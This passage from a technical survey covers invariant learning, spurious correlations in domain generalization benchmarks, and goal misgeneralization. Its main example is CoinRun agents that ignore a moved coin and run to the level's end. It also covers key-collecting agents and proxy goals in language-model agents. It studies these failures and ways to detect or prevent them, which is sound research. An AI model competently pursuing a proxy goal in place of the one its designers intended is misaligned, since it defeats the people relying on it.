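Behnam and Wang tested the theorems' assumptions more directly by checking whether any of the three kinds of invariance held exactly in the features that SaCRL had learned on PACS. These included the fixed class-conditional distributions that ISR and feature matching require, and the fixed relation between features and label that IRM requires. The test rejected all three for every choice of training styles. The violations may have been small, but the guarantees assume exact invariance.

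### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

The success of ERM on these benchmarks might mean that spurious features are rarely a problem in practice. Comparisons of many models seem to support this view, because models with higher accuracy on data like the training data usually also have higher accuracy in new environments. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, would be surprising if the more accurate models relied on features that fail elsewhere.

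In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain ERM's lead differently, arguing that many popular benchmarks do not include the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. If so, the lead results from how researchers chose the test data and is weak evidence of how ERM would perform under a harmful shift.

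A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an invariant feature c and a spurious feature s each have class mean 1 and variance 1 in training, and are independent within each class. A classifier uses the score c + w·s, where w is the weight on the spurious feature. In the test environment, the class mean of s changes but the variances stay the same.

| Weight w | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, mean of s = 0.5 | Test accuracy, mean of s = 0 | Test accuracy, mean of s = −1 |
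|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 87% | 81% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 86% | 76% | 50% |

If the mean of s falls only by half, both classifiers that use s still do better than the invariant one. Using s does harm only when its relation to the label weakens further or reverses. A classifier that weights both features equally matches the invariant one when the mean is about 0.41. A benchmark in which the mean never falls below this value would favour ERM, even though s is spurious.

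An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives theoretical evidence that a benchmark is a reliable test when spurious correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test environment. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* notes the problem that many commonly used benchmarks do have this relation, which is called accuracy on the line.

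Averages can also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search the test data for examples on which models that are better overall do worse. In widely used benchmarks, they found sets of such examples that sometimes made up more than half of the test data. Such a search could find some examples by chance, but the examples in each set also shared recognizable features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

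The choice of environments also affects averages. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) starts with a three-environment version of Colored MNIST. Colour is positively correlated with the label in two environments and negatively correlated in the third, where standard methods fail. Adding another environment with a positive correlation left a large gap between the worst and the median environment, but adding one with a negative correlation made the gap much smaller because the training data then included an example of the reversal.

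These findings weaken the evidence from DomainBed and WILDS both for and against IRM. A tie between ERM and IRM on a benchmark without harmful shifts does not show whether IRM would succeed or fail when such shifts occur.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining makes the benchmarks harder to interpret. Most methods start from a model pretrained on a large image collection, which may include images similar to those in the supposedly unseen environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard problem definition does not address pretrained weights, and that researchers need to reduce the risk of leaking information about the test data.

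In Behnam and Wang's results on PACS, ERM with the same pretrained features reached 93 percent accuracy when photographs were the new environment but only 38 percent when sketches were. The features came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, and this may explain part of the difference. Sketches may also be harder to recognize after training on other styles.

Newer methods use models pretrained on web-scale data, and benchmark scores have risen dramatically. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that it is unclear whether the gains come from better methods or only from better pretraining. Earlier research had found that models used without further training do better on images that resemble their pretraining data. The paper finds that this similarity has only a limited effect in domain generalization, so similar images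 in the pretraining data may not explain all of the progress.

Large-scale pretraining does not by itself prevent reliance on spurious features. Although CLIP was trained on a very large collection of images, an ordinary linear classifier on its features reached only 53 percent accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticized the assumption that standard training on very large data sets is enough for reliable performance.

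Training on many different spurious correlations may help models handle new ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), on many types of spurious correlation and testing them on types absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the new types improved as the number of types used in fine-tuning increased.

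However, accuracy on ordinary examples fell. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding whichever answer the usual association favours. The experiment is therefore evidence that variety helps, but not that the models learned to use only invariant features. It also differs from the theorems' setting because the researchers varied the types of spurious correlation instead of the number of environments in which the same features shift.

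### Diversity on CelebA and Waterbirds

Zhou and colleagues tested more directly whether diverse environments help. They compared two versions each of CelebA and Waterbirds, which they call low and high diversity. The spurious feature had a shared bias of 0.9 in the low-diversity versions, meaning it was strongly related to the label across the environments, and a shared bias of zero in the high-diversity versions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

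| Data set | Method | Low diversity | High diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 76 | 89 | 13 |
| CelebA | IRM | 82 | 90 | 8 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 85 | 91 | 6 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68 | 84 | 16 |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74 | 86 | 12 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 79 | 87 | 8 |

All methods improved in the high-diversity version, but ERM improved the most. IRM's advantage over ERM fell from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds. This is probably because the high-diversity version also weakened the spurious correlation in the pooled data, so using the spurious feature reduced ERM's training loss by less. If greater differences between environments had mainly helped IRM detect the spurious feature, its advantage should have grown. A better test would vary the differences between environments while keeping the average strength of the correlation fixed.

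Zhou and colleagues also propose measuring diversity before choosing a method. For each feature of an ERM network, they calculate how much its correlation with the label varies between environments, then take the median over all features. This median rose from 0.18 to 0.38 on CelebA and from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds. They recommend collecting more varied environments when the median is low.

The measure is easy to calculate, but the same alternative explanation could account for its relation to accuracy in this comparison. Even when the median is high, some spurious directions may not vary.

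On Waterbirds, IRM's advantage over ERM shrank as the training set grew, from 6 points with 1,000 images to 5 points with 5,000 and 4 points with at least 10,000. The standard training set has only 4,795 images, so the larger sets must have included images from elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues do not explain where these came from.

### Constructed environments in text classification

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests IRM on environments deliberately built to reveal a spurious feature. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues used frozen features from DistilBERT, a small language model. ERM and IRM both trained the same linear last layer, so any difference between them came from the training objective.

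The researchers created spurious features, or shortcuts, in three ways. In the first, they inserted words that agreed with the label 70 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted words. In the third, they selected texts so that an existing feature matched the label in 70 or 90 percent of cases. In all three, the test environment reversed the relation. The table gives test accuracy in percent, first for ERM and then for IRM.

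| Source of the shortcut | Amazon book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points, but lost 2 to 12 points on data that resembled the training environments. Two environments were enough even though the model had 768 features. This fits the linear theory, since a single shortcut that changes only in strength behaves much like one spurious dimension, for which d_s + 1 = 2 environments are enough.

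The study also tested the effect of diversity between environments, which the comparison on CelebA and Waterbirds did not. It kept the average strength of the shortcut constant and varied only the difference between the two environments. With no difference, IRM did no better than ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to begin rejecting the shortcut, and its accuracy tended to rise as the difference increased.

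The researchers then used a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession in a set of 397,000 biographies. For ten pairs of professions, they selected biographies so that gender matched the typical pattern 99 percent of the time in one environment and 80 percent in the other. When the pattern was reversed, average accuracy was 43 percent for ERM and 79 percent for IRM. IRM was better for every pair, but its accuracy in telling attorneys from paralegals was only 47 percent.

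Results were less favourable when the shortcut had a meaning of its own. The researchers added the names of two actors to film reviews, one mostly to positive reviews and the other mostly to negative ones. A misleading name reduced ERM's accuracy from 76 to 57 percent. With a strong penalty, IRM's accuracy fell only from 72 to 67 percent, but its overall test accuracy was 70 percent, below ERM's 74. A weaker penalty gave IRM slightly better overall accuracy than ERM but left it much more sensitive to the names.

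All these experiments trained only the last layer. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that a fully trained network may have enough capacity to satisfy IRM's penalty without generalizing any better.

Natural environments have been less useful for IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* cites a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov that treated the genres in MultiNLI as environments and found limited benefits. IRM worked better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Genres may differ in many ways while the relation between a word such as "never" and the label stays the same. Building environments in which that relation changes requires knowing about the bias in advance, and someone who knows about it can often balance the data directly.

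## Designer-built variation in agent training

The designer of a game or simulator chooses how its levels differ, which nobody can do with existing hospitals or countries. The designer can therefore deliberately vary spurious features in as many directions as a theorem requires. However, designers can vary only the factors they think of, and they don't fully control the training data because it also depends on the agent's actions.

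Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designer intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presents the first experiments on it.

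Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. A program generated a different layout for each level, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

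Such an agent often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 percent of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.5 percent. Without the baseline, 59.1 percent might look like partial success.

A little variation in the right factor helped a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in only the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins everywhere. A maze game required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese within a region in one corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

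### How the theory applies

The linear theory has a counterpart for each part of this experiment.

| Term in the theory | Counterpart in CoinRun |
|---|---|
| Environment | A level, or a group of levels made with the same settings |
| Label | The reward |
| Invariant feature | Contact with the coin |
| Spurious feature | Arrival at the right-hand end |

If each level counts as an environment, the agents had 100,000 environments, far more than d_s + 1 for any plausible number of spurious dimensions. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so comparing levels could not distinguish the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general lemma that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere, a training process that guarantees only a capable agent may produce one that pursues the wrong goal.

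The theory also helps explain why 2 percent was enough without a special method such as IRM. Spurious features improve training accuracy in the linear Gaussian model, but in CoinRun, contact with the coin determines the reward exactly, and the end of the level adds no information about it. Once some levels have the coin elsewhere, running to the end earns less on average than going for the coin. Ordinary training then favours the intended goal, provided it optimizes well enough for this difference to affect what the agent learns.

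### The case for designed variation

Natural environments usually differ in many ways at once, but a designer can change one factor at a time, change several independently, or hold any of them constant. If ten nuisance factors enter the input linearly, a baseline and ten settings that each change one factor expose all ten directions. A covariance method such as ISR-Cov needs only two settings if the second widens the range of every factor. Designers can also hold many factors constant at once, which the logarithmic theorems for latent causes require and natural data rarely provide.

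Wide ranges also reduce the data needed. A method based on averages needs only 1/400 as many examples when a factor moves by two standard deviations instead of a tenth of one. Designers also know every level's exact settings, so they avoid the errors that come from using a hospital's name as a proxy for its scanner.

The designer's greatest advantage is being able to remove a spurious correlation instead of only revealing it. If the generator places the coin independently of everything else in every level, the end of the level no longer predicts the reward. Domain randomization, which draws each training level from a broad, fixed distribution, relies on this idea. It needs no algorithm for finding invariant features, but it works only for the factors the distribution varies.

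### Ten factors, three of them randomized

Suppose an agent has to fetch a coin in simulated rooms with ten nuisance factors. The designer randomizes wall colour, brightness and camera height. The other seven, including the coin's position and shininess, stay the same in every room.

If the input is a linear mixture, the rooms resemble the hospitals whose differences had only three causes. The average inputs vary in at most three directions, however many rooms the designer generates. A method that keeps all the stable directions would therefore also keep the seven spurious directions that the rooms don't expose. If the coin moves after training, the agent may fail as it did in CoinRun.

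A neural network complicates the count because it also computes nonlinear features, such as the square of brightness or the product of brightness and camera height. The table gives the number of independent features that can vary when a network computes all powers and products of the randomized factors up to a given degree.

| Highest degree | Three factors randomized | All ten randomized |
|---|---|---|
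| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 65 |
| 3 | 19 | 285 |

Nine moving directions could all be functions of the same three factors, with the other seven still unexposed, so a designer who finds nine cannot conclude that nearly all ten factors vary. Randomizing all ten solves this problem but raises the number of settings needed. If squares and products of the factors are included, a method based on averages could need 66 settings, which a level generator can easily supply.

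A different problem arises when a feature is the product of a factor that varies in training and one that does not. Suppose glare equals brightness times shininess, and shininess is 1 in every training room. Glare then always equals brightness, so the difference between them is always zero and looks invariant. The training data therefore cannot determine what weight the network should give this difference. If shininess is 2 in a new room, the difference equals the brightness, and any weight the network gave it affects the agent's behaviour.

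### Actions and rewards

In the linear models, each environment has a fixed distribution of data, but an agent's data depend on what it does. Suppose a level generator places half of the coins on the ground and half on high platforms. An agent that has learned only to run along the ground collects only the ground coins, so every rewarded moment shows a coin at ground level, even though the designer randomized coin height. The data change again as the agent improves, so a difference between two settings may reflect the agent's behaviour instead of the levels.

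The order of training can matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then retrained copies of these agents to find a different object, which gave 108 agents in all, and tested the agents' preferences on 276 pairs of objects.

Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the new goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Shape generally influenced preferences more than colour did. A theorem about unlimited data does not account for training order, but these results suggest that variation introduced late in training may not fully remove a proxy learned early. Brown and Young did not test this directly, because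 they changed the goal between stages, not the amount of variation.

Rewards are also less informative than labels. In another game that Langosco and colleagues tested, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

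Having a key helps cause the reward in both versions of the game, so keys are not a spurious feature in the usual sense, and a method that keeps only causes would keep them. The versions differ in how much an additional key is worth. An agent can therefore use the right features and still pursue the wrong goal. Language models may have a similar weakness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a key influenced an agent's behaviour in a grid world even when there was no door to unlock.

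### Invariant prediction in block MDPs

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the guarantees of invariant causal prediction (ICP) to agents. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a block MDP, the agent receives only an observation of the hidden state. The environments share states, dynamics and rewards but differ in how the observations arise, for example because the camera angle changes.

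The main theorem applies when observations consist of separate variables. It makes three assumptions:

- Each observation can come from only one hidden state.
- Given the variables at one time step, those at the next step are independent of each other.
- Each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

Under these assumptions, the agent can safely ignore every variable that does not affect the reward, either directly or through other variables over time. For example, when the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends directly on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the agent also needs their velocities because these determine later positions and angles.

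To find all these variables, the algorithm first runs ICP with the reward as the target. It then runs ICP with each variable it has found as the target, until it finds no new ones. As with ordinary ICP, a few environments can be enough if they intervene on the right variables. However, the method is limited to linear relations and small numbers of variables.

For images, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to predict rewards and future observations while hiding which environment an image came from. They bound the resulting error in the agent's estimates of future reward by

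(J_R + γ·L·J_D)/(1 − γ),

where J_R and J_D are the largest errors in the predicted rewards and states, L limits how quickly the estimates can change between similar states, and γ is the weight on rewards one step later. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times the numerator. J_R and J_D are maximums over all possible observations, so accurate predictions in the training environments do not ensure that the bound is small in a new one.

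The experiments used two or three training environments. In one experiment, the researchers added spurious inputs that were copies of the state, multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 in the test. Their method lost much less performance in the test than IRM or training on the pooled data did. Other experiments changed the background colour or the camera angle. Two environments are plausibly enough for such simple shifts, because the designers varied only one known factor at a time.

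Applying the theorem would not remove the proxy in CoinRun. The reward depends on whether the agent and the coin are in the same place, so the agent needs information about both positions. An agent with only this information could still run to the right and ignore the coin. The levels have to include coins in other places so that the agent loses reward when it does this.

### More levels or harder levels

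Procedural generation, in which a program creates levels automatically, makes it easy to add more of them. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and trained agents on different numbers of levels. Agents substantially overfitted to sets of fewer than 4,000 levels, and some overfitting remained at 16,000. They did best when the supply was unlimited, and saw about two million levels in that case. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents in 16 games needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

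These experiments drew training and test levels from the same generator, so their results are closer to the guarantees for a population of environments than to those for invariant features. The original CoinRun always put the coin at the far right, so its test levels could not distinguish an agent that had learned to get the coin from one that had learned to reach the end of the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training in which levels that separate the two goals are present but rare. Suppose the total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 percent of levels have the coin away from the end. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may produce this agent, even though it can lose the entire reward whenever the coin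 has moved. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that separate the goals is no greater than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates.

They propose minimizing the maximum regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs to the end can have a regret of 1 in a level where the coin has been moved, and this regret counts fully toward the maximum however rare the level is.

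If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is also at most ε, whatever mix of these levels it meets after training.

This guarantee requires a training process that can produce levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels, but it does not depend on linear mixing or a count of spurious dimensions. In the room with ten nuisance factors, a search over colour, brightness and camera height would never move the coin, so a low maximum regret would not protect against a moved coin.

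In practice, an algorithm acts as an adversary that looks for levels with high regret. One method, PLR, stores such levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also edits them to create similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both with domain randomization in three grid worlds. The table shows roughly what share of training levels had to separate the goals before domain randomization worked.

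| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2 percent that greatly helped in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. When ACCEL was given the exact best possible reward for each level, it learned the intended goal in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent. A real designer would rarely have this information. When ACCEL had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own results, it did worse than domain randomization in the game with keys and chests. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the levels with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated the regret there.

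The methods generally failed when no training level separated the goals. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create such levels. A designer therefore does not need to recognize the proxy in advance, but the editing tools must be able to change the relevant factor.

### Language-model agents

Developers now also train language models in large collections of environments, where the models call software tools, search for information or play text games. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score in four test domains from 18.4 to 38.5 percent, with smaller gains beyond 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns as the number rose from 50 to 75 and then 85. Its evidence is weaker because these steps added only 25 and 10 environments.

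These numbers do not show how the environments differed. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts in one environment, adding tasks under the same rules, or building environments with new rules. Only the last changes the rules, and agents often do badly when rules change.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two models in one of five environments at a time. Scores in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 points, while the average change in the other four ranged from −3 to +7 points. After training in a grid world, one model's score on a shopping task fell from 28.6 to 10.3 percent. Training on a mixture of environments gave better overall results. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise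 found that agents performed worse, to varying degrees, when the requests, tools, observations or domains changed.

Random variation can help even if it does not resemble the new environments. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to half of the training episodes. In a household task, for example, the text might describe a monitor showing a shopping page. By their formula, success in unseen environments rose by 6 to 33 percent relative to training without this text, though three of the percentages they print are higher than their success rates imply. The benefit was uneven, and in most cases the agents still did worse in unseen environments than before reinforcement learning.

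The closest parallel to the room with ten factors is a study by Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They rewrote the descriptions of software tools without changing what the tools could do, for example by merging several tools into one or splitting one action into several steps. An agent that had learned the task should be able to use any version. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on seven kinds of change and tested it on other kinds.

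| Tool descriptions in the test | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Kinds of change used in training | +14.6 points |
| A stronger version of a trained change | +11.2 points |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 points |
| New kinds of change | −2.4 points |

The gains extended to wider ranges and new combinations of the factors the designers had varied, but not to new factors. The last row is not decisive, because the untrained model already handled at least one of the new changes almost as well as it handled the original tools, which left little room for improvement. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning and tested the model on four existing benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 0.03 on the trained changes and 0.003 on the others. These tests measure whether an agent can complete a task, so they are only indirect evidence of which goal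 it learned.

### Checks a designer could run

Designers often judge diversity by coverage. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as broad, non-redundant coverage of tasks, states, tools and phrasing. The CoinRun levels covered a huge variety of layouts without ever separating the coin from the end of the level, so a more specific check is to measure which features move:

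1. Run the same fixed policy in every setting, so that changes in the agent's behaviour do not affect the comparison.
2. Record the network's features at comparable moments, such as just before a reward, and average them for each setting.
3. Apply principal component analysis to these averages. Compare random halves of the levels within each setting to estimate how much variation is noise.
4. Change each nuisance factor by itself in some test levels, including factors that training held constant, and check whether the resulting change in the features lies within the directions found in the third step.

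In the example with ten factors and linear features, the third step would find three directions, and the fourth would reveal the seven missing factors if the designer could name them. With nonlinear features, the fourth step is more informative than the number of directions because one factor can produce several directions.

A designer can also test behaviour directly by building levels in which the possible goals conflict. Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agents kept moving right in all 114 cases, which suggests that they were trying to move right rather than reach the wall. The researchers also compared 950 images with and without a coin and found that the coin made no clear difference to the network's estimate of future reward.

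Such tests can be small. In the experiments on tool descriptions, Liu and colleagues found that about 100 tasks per version ranked the versions by difficulty nearly as well as all 2,748 tasks. Shorter tests on isolated instructions were less reliable, because models often followed a format in a single call but failed to use it during a longer task.

A designer could estimate the risk from unidentified factors by holding one known factor constant in training, varying it in the test, and repeating this for each known factor. Large drops in performance would show that the agent tends to rely on whatever stays constant. Small drops would give only limited reassurance, since the factors a designer overlooks may differ from the known ones.
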